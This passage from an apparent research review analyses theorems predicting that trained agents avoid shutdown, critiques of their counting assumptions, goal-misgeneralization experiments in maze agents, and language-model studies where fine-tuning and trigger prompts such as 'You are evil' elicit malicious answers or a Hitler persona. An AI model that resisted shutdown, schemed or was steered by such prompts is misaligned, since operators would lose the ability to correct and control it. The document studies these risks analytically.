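If death is worth 0, the sign of the other rewards determines whether the agent avoids it. Martin and colleagues consider a version of the agent that knows its environment and always has some action with a value other than 0. This agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks death if they are all negative. Shifting every reward from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 therefore reverses its behaviour.

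The same reversal occurs with the three rooms. The table shows how often the agent accepts shutdown when the unknown rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from the given range.

| Range of rewards | Off pays nothing | Off pays once | Off pays forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 0.025% | 25% |
| −1 to 1 | 12.5% | 12.6% | 25% |
| −1 to 0 | 100% | 86% | 25% |

In the bottom row, every reward is negative. An agent that shuts down takes the loss from being off once, while an agent that stays in a room takes that room's loss ten times. Shutdown is therefore best unless some room's loss is less than a tenth of the loss from being off. The theorem's 25% limit doesn't hold here because its proof assumes that no reward is negative. If the agent instead keeps receiving the reward for being off forever, the sign makes no difference, because shutting down doesn't end the losses.

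Negative rewards are common in practice, because designers often charge an agent for each step to make it hurry. Suppose each step short of the goal costs 0.1, reaching the goal pays 1 and shutting down pays 0. Without discounting, an agent d steps from the goal earns

1 − 0.1 × (d − 1)

by going there. At eleven steps this is 0, and at any greater distance the agent does better by shutting down. The prediction has reversed even though the agent is pursuing exactly the goal its operators named.

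Discounting shortens the distance at which a goal is still worth pursuing. With γ = 0.9, the limit is seven steps, since a goal eight steps away is worth −0.04. In the room of 25 squares, an agent in the corner opposite the red key would switch itself off when told to fetch it. Training in a room without an off switch would not reveal this. Wandering forever gives a total reward of −1 with the step penalty, so walking to the key is better from any square, and it is also better without the penalty.

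Time penalties also matter when the agent can't reach its goal. Under the intended objective, the agent is then indifferent between waiting and shutting down if there is no penalty, but any penalty makes shutting down strictly better. To predict whether an agent with a named goal will avoid shutdown, an observer therefore needs to know whether the agent has learned a time penalty, and roughly how large it is compared with the value of the goal.

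### Splitting a room in two

The count also depends on how finely we describe the rooms. Suppose each room has a lamp that the agent can leave on or off when it settles there. If the lamp is part of the state, the agent can stay forever in any of six states instead of three. The guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown rises from 3/4 to 6/7.

If the agent had an independent reward for each of the six states, and being off gave a reward once, it would accept shutdown under only one goal in seven million, compared with one in 4,000 before. But an agent that doesn't care about lamps gives both versions of a room the same reward, and it would still accept shutdown under one goal in 4,000. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of just one version of a room would produce a goal that depends on the lamp, which this agent could not have.

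The ratio of ways of staying on to ways of being off doesn't change if the detail splits both sides equally. If there were a lamp beside the switched-off agent as well, there would be two ways of being off and six ways of staying on. The ratio would again be three to one, and the guaranteed share would return to 3/4. Details rarely split both sides equally, because a running agent can usually change more of its surroundings than one that is off.

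*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* counts outcomes this way for the game Montezuma's Revenge. The agents choose which screen to be looking at after 1,000 steps, and every possible screen has its own reward. An agent that leaves the first room can reach far more screens, partly because it can produce more combinations of points and more inventories. The number n in the theorem is the number of screens that require leaving, divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Treating screens that differ only in the score as one outcome would therefore change n without changing the game.

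### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but which it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the ordinary rooms. The theorem by Turner and colleagues then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many goals as staying out.

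For example, suppose Dreamland has 30 states, and the agent can enter any of them on its next step and stay there forever. If the rewards for these states and the three rooms are independent and have the same distribution, the best of the 33 states is in Dreamland with probability 30/33, or 10/11. The counting argument that predicted an agent would refuse to be switched off therefore now predicts that it will enter Dreamland and stay there.

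Thorstad argues that a defender of the theorem has two possible answers, and that both are costly:

- The defender can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then the danger is easy to remove, because designers could simply teach their agents about Dreamland.
- The defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. But that abandons the style of counting behind the original prediction. If swapping one shutdown state for thirty wouldn't change what the agent does, then the fact that shutdown is a single state says little about whether the agent will avoid it.

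Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the second answer. In the example, if the agent assigns the same reward to all thirty states, it enters Dreamland with probability 1/4 instead of 10/11, even though the map of the environment is the same.

The first answer is weaker than it appears for a goal-conditioned agent. Suppose the agent's objective is the named goal plus residual rewards of up to 1, and its operators send it to room A. Staying there is worth at least 10 and the best state in Dreamland is worth at most 10, so the agent never strictly prefers Dreamland. The trap would catch agents whose objectives are unrelated to their goal inputs, but not agents that avoid shutdown in order to pursue the goal they were given. Dreamland therefore works better as an objection to the count than as a safeguard.

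### Counting what an agent could value

The best reply to Dreamland is to permute the values of features an agent could plausibly care about, rather than the rewards of individual states. If the agent in the example cares only about which room it is in or whether it is dreaming, there are four values to permute, regardless of how many kinds of sheep there are to count. A quarter of the goals then favor Dreamland, and the same share favors a shutdown state that gives reward forever. For the same reason, lamps no longer affect the count.

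We can test this reply on the earlier example from Montezuma's Revenge, in which swapping the values of a key and a sword makes an agent leave the first room. In that example, Turner and Tadepalli assume that every item has a different positive value. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. If it can also explore the next three rooms, it can finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key.

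The swap makes no difference to a fully competent agent, though, because a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone under every assignment of positive values, so the agent always leaves. The swap matters only for a less capable agent that can fetch either item but not both. Such an agent stays in exactly half of the cases, so the count alone gives a much weaker prediction than the comparison of screens.

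The result also depends on the items being desirable. Suppose one of the four kinds of item has a positive value and the other three have negative values. The agent then has a reason to leave the first room only if the sword is the desirable item, which is true in a quarter of the assignments. Permuting features removes the arbitrary counting of screens, but the prediction then depends mostly on an assumption about what the agent wants.

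The reply therefore works against Dreamland, but it needs a list of things the agent might value, which can't be derived from a map of the environment. The original theorem needed only the map. The maze agents that looked for brightness in the green channel of an image show how easily such a list could omit the feature that matters. The features on the list can also be subdivided, just as rooms can.

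### Power as a partial ordering

Some of these difficulties come from adding up rewards step by step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids this by using decision trees that end in final outcomes. An agent has a utility for each outcome and maximises its expected utility, so there is no need to specify how many times a state's reward is counted. The agent's power at any point is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there.

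Tarsney supposes that an observer knows almost nothing about the utilities. Permuting them among the outcomes doesn't change their probability, no range of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Consider a choice between two positions, X and Y:

| How X compares with Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers everything Y offers, and more | More likely to choose X |
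| X extends what Y offers in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers more than Y after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose X |
| X extends Y in every direction after relabelling | More likely to choose X |

The result in the second row is especially useful for goal mappings because it needs no assumption about how training draws the mapping. It holds for any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one position extends another in every direction, the agent prefers the first under every goal input that doesn't make it indifferent. The earlier joint predictions for several inputs needed much stronger assumptions.

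Survival fits this scheme if a running agent can, by doing nothing, produce the same result as being off. An agent that stays on can then reach every outcome available to one that is off, and usually more. But this assumes that the agent values idling and being off equally. The two outcomes differ if the agent has been asked to stop or is penalized for each step.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices in this way. In an example with four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6.

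- An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Eliminating the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 from the other position.
- An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and three at 0. It gets 1/3 by eliminating a bad outcome and 1/2 by promoting the good one.

Permuting the utilities never turns an agent of one type into the other, so an observer who knows only that all permutations are equally likely can't say which position the agent will probably choose. Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, so for many of them the observer can't say which option is more likely.

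Predictions are more definite when an agent could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any expected-utility maximiser, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with poor alternatives might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. Tarsney thinks the general tendency to seek power may be of relatively little help in predicting what an agent will do when many agents compete, none can hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking it is dangerous.

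### Gallow's random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* goes further by letting an agent care about its own choices. In what Gallow calls a *grand world* decision, every outcome includes the act that led to it, so different acts never lead to the same outcome. Getting a cup of tea by waiting and getting it by asking are different outcomes, and the agent may prefer either. Gallow assumes that the agent's desires for different outcomes are independent, have the same average strength and are symmetric around that average.

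Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either act in any pair when it makes a one-off decision. With n acts available, it chooses any particular one with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If the acts are shutdown and three alternatives, the probability that it chooses shutdown is at least 12.5%, which is 500 times the 0.025% in the original example.

The two figures are consistent because they use different reward ranges. When rewards run from −1 to 1, every option in the three-room example is worth 0 on average, so Gallow's conditions hold. The agent then shuts down for a one-off reward in 12.6% of draws, just above the minimum. When rewards run from 0 to 1, staying in a room is worth 5 on average and shutting down is worth 0.5. Nearly all of the difference between the figures comes from assuming that existing for longer is worth more on average.

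Gallow finds that an agent whose desires are drawn at random from a normal distribution is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, which can favour shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which has one guaranteed outcome, or take one of two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes that no other act shares. It shuts down about 37% of the time, rather than the third we would expect if it favoured none of the three options. Gallow points out that keeping a new and disruptive agent running may well leave more to chance than ending its existence.

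Agents with random desires also favour acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If the prizes' values are independent and have the same distribution, the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10, which is the chance that the best prize comes later. Shutdown is unlikely for the same reason when there are many rooms.

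But predicting that an agent will favour options with more later choices can mean predicting that it will risk destruction. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible plans, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

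The remaining tendency is for an agent to preserve its current desires. Suppose changing its desires would make it choose prize a, while keeping them would leave it free to choose a or b. Even if it cares whether its desires change, it is more likely than not to keep them. If its desires are independent and identically distributed, the probability that it keeps them is 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the general principle, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their objection would matter for goal-conditioned agents whose operators can replace the goal input partway through an episode, a case that the theorem for mappings excludes.

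Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the view that advanced AI would lead to catastrophe by default, partly because a tendency can make an act more likely without making it likely. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow defended the account of rationality as standard and said that the right target for objections was how probability was spread over an agent's desires.

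## Is the learned mapping like a random draw from the compatible ones?

Nearly every probability so far depends on how likely training is to produce each compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar assume that all of them are equally likely. Alexander Turner, lead author on the theorems they had built on, was the main critic of this assumption in a 2023 online exchange about their paper.

### The cheese and the corner

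Turner's test case was a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues trained and that Mini and colleagues, including Turner, later studied in detail. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and the network earned a reward only when the mouse it controlled reached the cheese. In new mazes, the mouse usually went to the cheese or the top right corner, but sometimes it reached neither.

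This result would be very unlikely under a uniform draw. The state includes the walls and the position of the cheese, so each square of each new maze has its own reward, which training does not determine. In Turner's example, one compatible goal matches the training reward in the training mazes and rewards only the bottom left square in all other mazes. Suppose each new maze has 100 open squares, and a patient agent settles on the square it values most. The chance that this square is either the cheese's or the corner is 2 in 100, and the chance that this happens in ten new mazes in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁷.

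Turner instead preferred the hypothesis that networks develop motivations related to obvious correlates of their past rewards. Before seeing how the network behaved in new mazes, he had used it to predict that the network would tend to go to the top right block and seek cheese more strongly once there. The hypothesis is informal, and Krakovna objected that nobody had defined "motivations" precisely enough to tell what the hypothesis rules out. Turner replied that the prediction was still clear enough to check.

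Krakovna accepted that the compatible set does not, in general, predict what a network will do in new situations, but the paper claimed that the set can still predict power-seeking. For example, suppose each of the ten mazes also has an off switch, and being off gives a reward on every step, as staying on a square does. The switch is then the most valued of 101 options with probability 1/101, and the agent avoids it in all ten mazes with probability 91%. Assuming a random draw from the compatible set therefore gives a confident prediction about the switch, even though it predicts very poorly where the mouse will go.

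But confidence in the forecast about the switch isn't a reason to believe it. If the mouse's destinations have refuted the uniform draw, the forecast needs other support. Krakovna argued that motivations based on correlates of reward are compatible goals in a broad sense, and that an agent pursuing them should show some power-seeking because power helps to bring about many kinds of reward. This is plausible in the maze, where a mouse that wants cheese or a corner gets neither once it is switched off. However, this argument relies on what the agent probably wants rather than on a count of everything it might want. Turner also expects agents with goals to seek power, but thinks the theorem provides no valid argument for this.

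### Does the theorem need an inner reward function?

Turner also objected to describing what a network learns as a reward function. In reinforcement learning, training uses the reward signal to adjust the network. The finished network need not contain a copy of that signal, or a substitute, that it tries to maximise. Turner cited the CoinRun agent, whose action-choosing and reward-estimating parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

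Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, replied that the theorem does not require this. An agent acts optimally for a reward function if its choices are the best ones under that function, whether or not any part of the network computes it. Filan compared the component that estimates reward to a label stating a moving object's momentum. Momentum is conserved even if the label is wrong, and an agent's actions can fit a reward function even if the component's estimate is wrong. Krakovna agreed and explained that the paper's references to internal representations were meant to include implicit ones.

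This answers the objection about mechanism but makes the theorem less informative about real networks. A reward function that is 0 everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so a trained agent trivially fits some compatible reward function. Turner similarly argued that one can nearly always find a reward function to explain behaviour after the fact. The important question is which functions are likely, and the theorem addresses it only by assuming a uniform draw.

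The title of Krakovna and Kramar's paper uses two words, "probable" and "predictive", that help to separate the issues. A notion of an agent's objective is *probable* if there is a good argument that trained systems will have such an objective. It is *predictive* if knowing that a system has one, and how it behaved in training, lets us predict important parts of its behaviour in new situations. By the end of the exchange, Turner agreed that power-seeking follows from the paper's assumptions but still denied that they are likely to hold.

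The maze network provides some evidence for each side. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in the eleven cheese-tracking channels with values recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore represents where the cheese is and acts on that information, which is some evidence that it has an internal goal. However, the experiment does not reveal a single quantity that weighs the cheese against the corner.

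Turner suspected that the network's priorities might change as the mouse moved through a maze, in which case no fixed set of rewards would describe them. He quoted an earlier analysis of a simple fixed model that might describe them, with a reward on every step for being close to the corner, a bonus for sharing a square with the cheese, and a discount factor. The analysis described the model as unlikely to survive a detailed check but worth a fair test.

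### How much bias does the theorem tolerate?

The theorem does not need an exactly uniform draw. In the single-goal case, if each of the n swapped versions of a goal that accepts shutdown is at least q times as likely as the original, the agent accepts shutdown with a probability of at most 1/(1 + nq). If the original is at most k times as likely as each swapped version, q is 1/k, and the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + k).

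| Largest bias towards shutdown, k | n = 3 | n = 25 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 75% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 23% | 71% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 20% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% | 50% |

With three alternatives, a tenfold bias is enough to make the guarantee useless. With a thousand, it hardly matters.

The bias can also differ between swaps. If the goal that accepts shutdown is k₁ times as likely as its first swapped version, k₂ times as likely as its second, and so on, then nq in the limit becomes 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … A single realistic alternative can therefore add more to this sum than many far-fetched ones. If every goal that accepts shutdown has one swapped version that is just as likely, the agent avoids shutdown at least half the time, however improbable the other versions are.

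Some biases don't affect the prediction about shutdown. In the room with the red key, the blue ball and the green box, there were 64 ways to read the three goal inputs, and four of these applied one rule to all three. If a network has a 90% chance of learning one of those four, and mappings within each group are equally likely, then each of the four has a probability of 22.5% and each of the other 60 has about 0.17%. All 64 avoid the off switch, so this uneven draw gives the same prediction as a uniform one. Training undermines the theorem's prediction only if it favours goals that accept shutdown over their own swapped versions.

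Joint predictions about several goal inputs are more sensitive to bias. With independent swaps and no bias, the chance that an agent accepts shutdown under all five new inputs was at most 1 in 1,024. If each swap of an input's rewards can make a mapping up to ten times less likely, that limit rises to (10/13)⁵, or about 27%.

### Do more alternatives always help?

A capable agent in a rich environment has an enormous number of ways to stay on. The last column of the table suggests that the theorem should still hold under a moderate bias when n is this large, but that is true only if k stays about the same as n grows.

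Thorstad gives an example in which it doesn't. He considers helping an old lady across the street mildly good and robbing her terrible. Exchanging those two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Nor does it help to add blackmail and murder to the list, although this greatly increases the number of rearranged values that favour crime. To put the example in terms of the bound, suppose that people have a 1% chance of ending up with criminal values, divided equally among n crimes. Helping is then 99n times as likely as each particular crime, and the bound guarantees crime with a probability of only

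n/(n + 99n) = 1%

whatever n is. Thorstad thinks the same about an advanced agent that prefers to be shut down. If it has some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training, the number of harmful things it could do instead is no reason to think that it nearly learned to want one of them.

The analogy is strongest where training has taught the agent something relevant. Most people are taught repeatedly not to rob as they grow up. The theorem concerns a shutdown setting that is cut off from everything in training, and a maze agent that has never encountered an off switch has had no comparable lesson. Thorstad, however, has in mind a superintelligent agent that could work out that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Assuming a uniform draw looks much less reasonable for such an agent than for the maze agent.

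The dispute is part of a wider one about counting arguments. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. One prominent example concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system hides its real goals so it can gain power later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in a report that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas a system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific one.

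Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that this reasoning would also lead us to expect neural networks to memorise their training data and fail on everything else, because far more of the functions that fit the data go wrong elsewhere than go right. Trained networks usually do much better than that. The earlier puzzle about whole numbers is similar, since only one in 19 of the functions that fitted the first three answers gave the natural fourth.

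Carlsmith had already warned against treating all goals as equally likely without considering what networks tend to learn. Other defenders of the counting argument replied that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. They said we should count programs or settings of a network's parameters, and that many different settings can produce the same simple function. Belrose answered that such counts give much weaker support for the prediction of scheming. Some participants who still took scheming seriously agreed that a strict count of goals was poor evidence for it.

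The objection applies both to Krakovna and Kramar, who count reward functions, and to the extension to mappings, which counts functions from goal inputs to reward functions. It weakens these arguments less than it weakens a simple count, because the bound compares only goals that differ by a swap. A function that generalises well may be vastly simpler than one that memorises, but a goal that rewards only being off is about as simple as one that rewards only being in room A, so a bias towards simplicity gives no obvious reason to favour either goal.

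That changes when there are a great many rooms. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a summary of a discussion about CoinRun, asks whether training has an implicit Occam's razor that selects simple goals. Suppose that it does, that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability, and that each goal rewards a single outcome. With 1,024 rooms, it takes 10 bits to pick out one of them. There is only one off switch, so suppose that "off" takes 3 bits. Being off is then 2⁷ = 128 times as likely a goal as any particular room, and the agent avoids shutdown with probability

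1,024/(1,024 + 128) = 8/9

With about a million rooms, it takes 20 bits to pick out one. Being off is now 131,072 times as likely as being in any particular room, but the probability of being in some room is still 8/9. Under a uniform draw, that probability would have risen from 99.9% to 99.9999%. Adding rooms doesn't raise it here because each room becomes less likely in proportion to the number of rooms.

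The answer depends on how simple "off" is. If its complexity were 1 bit, the agent would avoid shutdown two-thirds of the time. The answer also depends on what counts as simple for a neural network, which is an open question. Belrose was working on that question at the time and expected simplicity for a neural network to have nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Counting bits, as above, therefore shows how a simplicity bias could limit the theorem, but not how large the effect is in practice.

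### Can an agent's training history predict its goal?

Brown and Young provide the most systematic evidence about which compatible goals agents learn. Their agents move around eight-by-eight mazes in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The object to reach has one of three colours and one of four shapes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching it, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other move. It has at most 200 moves.

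The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then retrained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which made 96 more agents and 108 in all. A second analysis added 190 agents, many of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298. Every agent faced all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. The set included one colour and two shapes that no training goal had.

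An agent that has only seen red crosses has learned nothing about how much a blue ring should be worth compared with a black diamond. Its choices between such objects were still consistent. When one score per object was fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This isn't evidence against a random draw, because an agent with a randomly drawn goal would also rank objects consistently.

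The rankings depend on the training, which is evidence against a random draw. Even the usual preference for shape over colour had exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only a little about diamonds. Agents usually kept their values from the first stage of training through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

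Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, represents each agent by ten hidden numbers and adjusts them as if each stage of training were increasing the agent's chance of choosing the goal object. It uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Most of these parameters describe how training on one feature changes the value of that feature and others. The table shows each method's average error, measured as KL divergence from the observed choices.

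| How the prediction is made | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for each object and for reaching neither | 0.368 |
| 57 parameters, using only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| 57 parameters, using all stages but ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| 57 parameters, using the full history | 0.151 |
| A separate score for every agent and object, fitted to the choices themselves (7,152 numbers) | 0.092 |

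The model also worked for two-stage agents when it was fitted only to single-stage ones. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal chances. The order of the stages made little difference overall, though it had a large effect on some agents.

Under a uniform draw, any two untrained objects are interchangeable, so the best comparison leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. In the remaining episodes, the model's error was 0.075, compared with 0.142 for a prediction of even odds. In most of the pairs, neither object had been a training goal. With the published parameters, the model predicts that an agent trained only on red crosses will choose a blue cross over a red ring in 87% of the episodes in which it reaches either. If the rewards for the two objects were interchangeable, it would choose each half the time.

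These agents had no goal input and no option to shut down, so the study does not measure k for the goals that matter to the theorem. It also used only one type of network and one agent per training history. But it does show that someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict its goal much better than by assuming that all compatible goals are equally likely.

The design of these mazes also suggests how a bias towards shutdown could arise. Whenever an agent reached its object, the episode ended and the penalties stopped. An agent whose only goal was to end the episode as soon as possible would have behaved perfectly in training, so this goal is compatible, and it would lead the agent to an off switch. If networks tend to value whatever regularly accompanies reward, the end of the episode is an obvious thing for them to value. But the network never receives an image of a finished episode,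 so it may have no input to associate with that value.

### What changes when only the random seed changes?

In practice, the random seed is the closest thing to a random draw of goals. It sets a network's initial weights and selects its training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied the seed to measure how much chance matters, training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes.

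In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds, then chose between a red line and a yellow gem. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and could still navigate. When the researchers trained new agents on plain black backgrounds, the choices between the red line and the gem were much more varied, and looked more like those between a green line and the gem. The choice of object was equally ambiguous in both experiments, but changing the background changed the odds of each outcome. Those odds therefore can't depend only on which goals for the objects are compatible with training.

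This also helps explain why some studies find that agents follow colour and others find that they follow shape. An agent that detects yellow through a single colour channel may seem to prefer either colour or shape, depending on the objects in the test. Brown and Young used red and blue, which occupy one channel each, and black, which was also the colour of the walls. The two studies also used different networks. A preference found in one set of mazes therefore does not reliably predict the bias in another.

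Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels and can be detected in more ways. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines on offer were in a single channel. If one seed in 500 produced an agent with an unusual attitude to being switched off, researchers would need to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and would probably miss it if they trained only one agent for each training history.

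### One agent, several goals

Experiments suggest that an agent can pursue several objectives under the same goal input, whereas a random draw would give it one lasting objective for each input. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment where a goal input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one over another. They suggest that subtle features of the environment act as a second, hidden goal input.

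The maze network shows a similar pattern. Mini and colleagues predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese using only the distance from the cheese to the corner and two measures of the distance from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach it. The results were mostly similar for more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different regions. Part of what looks like chance in the mouse's choice is therefore a response to the maze's layout.

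The formal theory can accommodate this because the layout is part of the state, so a single reward function can favour the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. But the practical meaning of a shutdown probability depends on whether an agent's goal varies with the layout. Suppose the chance of accepting shutdown is 1/4, the theorem's limit for three recurrent states, and operators use the agent in ten different buildings. If training gives the agent one goal for all ten, a quarter of agents accept shutdown in every building and the rest accept it in none. If the goal is drawn independently for each building, 94% of agents accept shutdown in at least one building, and about 92% avoid it in at least six.

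### What do new goal inputs reveal?

A uniform draw over unrestricted mappings looks doubtful for a goal-conditioned agent, because the robot model that Guo and colleagues tested did much better with new instructions than with none. An agent's design can also bias which mapping it learns. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. An estimator that rejects unsuitable targets reduces goal misgeneralization, even if the part that proposes them has not improved. Two agents with the same training record could therefore pursue different objectives if only one of them filters its targets.

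The effect of good generalization on the shutdown prediction depends on the new input. In the earlier example of a room with 25 squares and an off switch, each possible objective rewards one of 26 outcomes, and the agent has trained on 24 of the squares. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of pursuing whatever outcome a new input names, with the other 20% split equally among the remaining 25 outcomes, or 0.8% each.

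| New goal input | Accepts shutdown, uniform draw | Accepts shutdown, 80% generalization |
|---|---|---|
| The last square | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| "Switch yourself off" | 3.8% | 80% |

When the input names a square, the bias makes the agent more likely to avoid shutdown than the theorem suggests. When the input is an instruction to switch off, the goal of being off is 100 times as likely as each alternative. With k = 100 and n = 25, the bound guarantees only that the agent avoids shutdown at least 20% of the time, and this agent does so exactly 20% of the time.

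No single value of k describes such an agent, and success with one type of input may be weak evidence of success with another. An agent that has only received the names of squares may have learned a rule that works for every square in the room but gives no sensible interpretation of "switch yourself off". Its record with new squares would then be no evidence that it has an 80% chance of obeying that request.

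## Do the predictions carry over to language models given instructions?

Krakovna and Kramar's argument doesn't directly cover a language model told to switch itself off. In the 2023 exchange, Krakovna said that the argument assumes standard reinforcement learning and isn't meant to cover language models, although some version of it might hold for fine-tuned ones. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the behaviour of a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text. Turner agreed that the theorem leaves out a common feature of fine-tuning, a penalty for departing from the pretrained model.

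The penalty gives some actions a head start. In the usual version, fine-tuning maximises the expected return minus β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the pretrained ones. For a single choice, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to

pretrained probability × exp(return/β)

Suppose the pretrained model shuts down 97% of the time when asked, and has three ways of staying on, each of which it takes 1% of the time. One way of staying on earns a return of 10, and the other options earn nothing. With β = 1, the fine-tuned model almost always stays on. With β = 5, it still shuts down 91% of the time, whichever of the three ways earns the 10. At β = 5, no swap of these rewards makes the model more likely to stay on than to shut down, so the counting argument fails at its first condition. A pretrained model that tended to stay on would create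 the opposite bias.

We can still treat an instruction as a goal input, because one network receives many instructions, and its developers want it to follow each one but see how it behaves under only some of them. The comparison fits a system prompt best, since it comes before the conversation and stays in place, while a user's request can change halfway through. Fine-tuning also often trains the model to imitate example answers, with no reward to maximise. As with the robot arms that copied demonstrations, the model's behaviour may not come from an objective.

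### Changing the instruction used in training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Developers use *inoculation prompting* to try to prevent this. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, and they remove the instruction afterwards.

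Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example. The resulting model behaved well with no system prompt and with one asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

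In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested why the method works. They trained a model to give playful, brief answers on half of a set of 3,372 instructions and evaluated it on the other half. When the training instructions also asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did under neutral instructions, but hardly any briefer. The more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the less of that trait the model tended to learn. If the instruction brought out too much of the trait, training could even reduce it.

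Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined more closely how inoculated models behave under other instructions in *Conditional misalignment*. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4.1 with eight random seeds. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced malicious answers, but not from the original model or from models fine-tuned on secure code.

Another of their experiments varied the wording more systematically. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. The system prompt in training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The researchers then asked each model its name, using the same format. Without inoculation, models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The table shows the results for nine of the ten inoculated models, excluding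 the one in which inoculation failed.

| System prompt in the test | How often the models called themselves Hitler |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never |
| The one used in training | Nearly always |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |
| "Never adopt any unexpected characters" | At a substantial rate |

These results don't fit several of the mappings considered earlier. If each instruction had its own unrelated objective, training under one system prompt couldn't change behaviour under another. If the models ignored their instructions, removing the prompt would make no difference. If they followed the intended mapping, telling them never to adopt unexpected characters would not bring out the persona. The results fit better with a mapping to a correlated feature, as when an agent takes "red key" to mean anything red. Here the feature seems to be the wording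 or form of the prompt, much more than its meaning.

An experiment without inoculation supports this reading. GPT-4.1 learned from examples in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, then answered ordinary questions normally. When the researchers presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were malicious, even though the new prompt said that the answer did "not intentionally contain errors". For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

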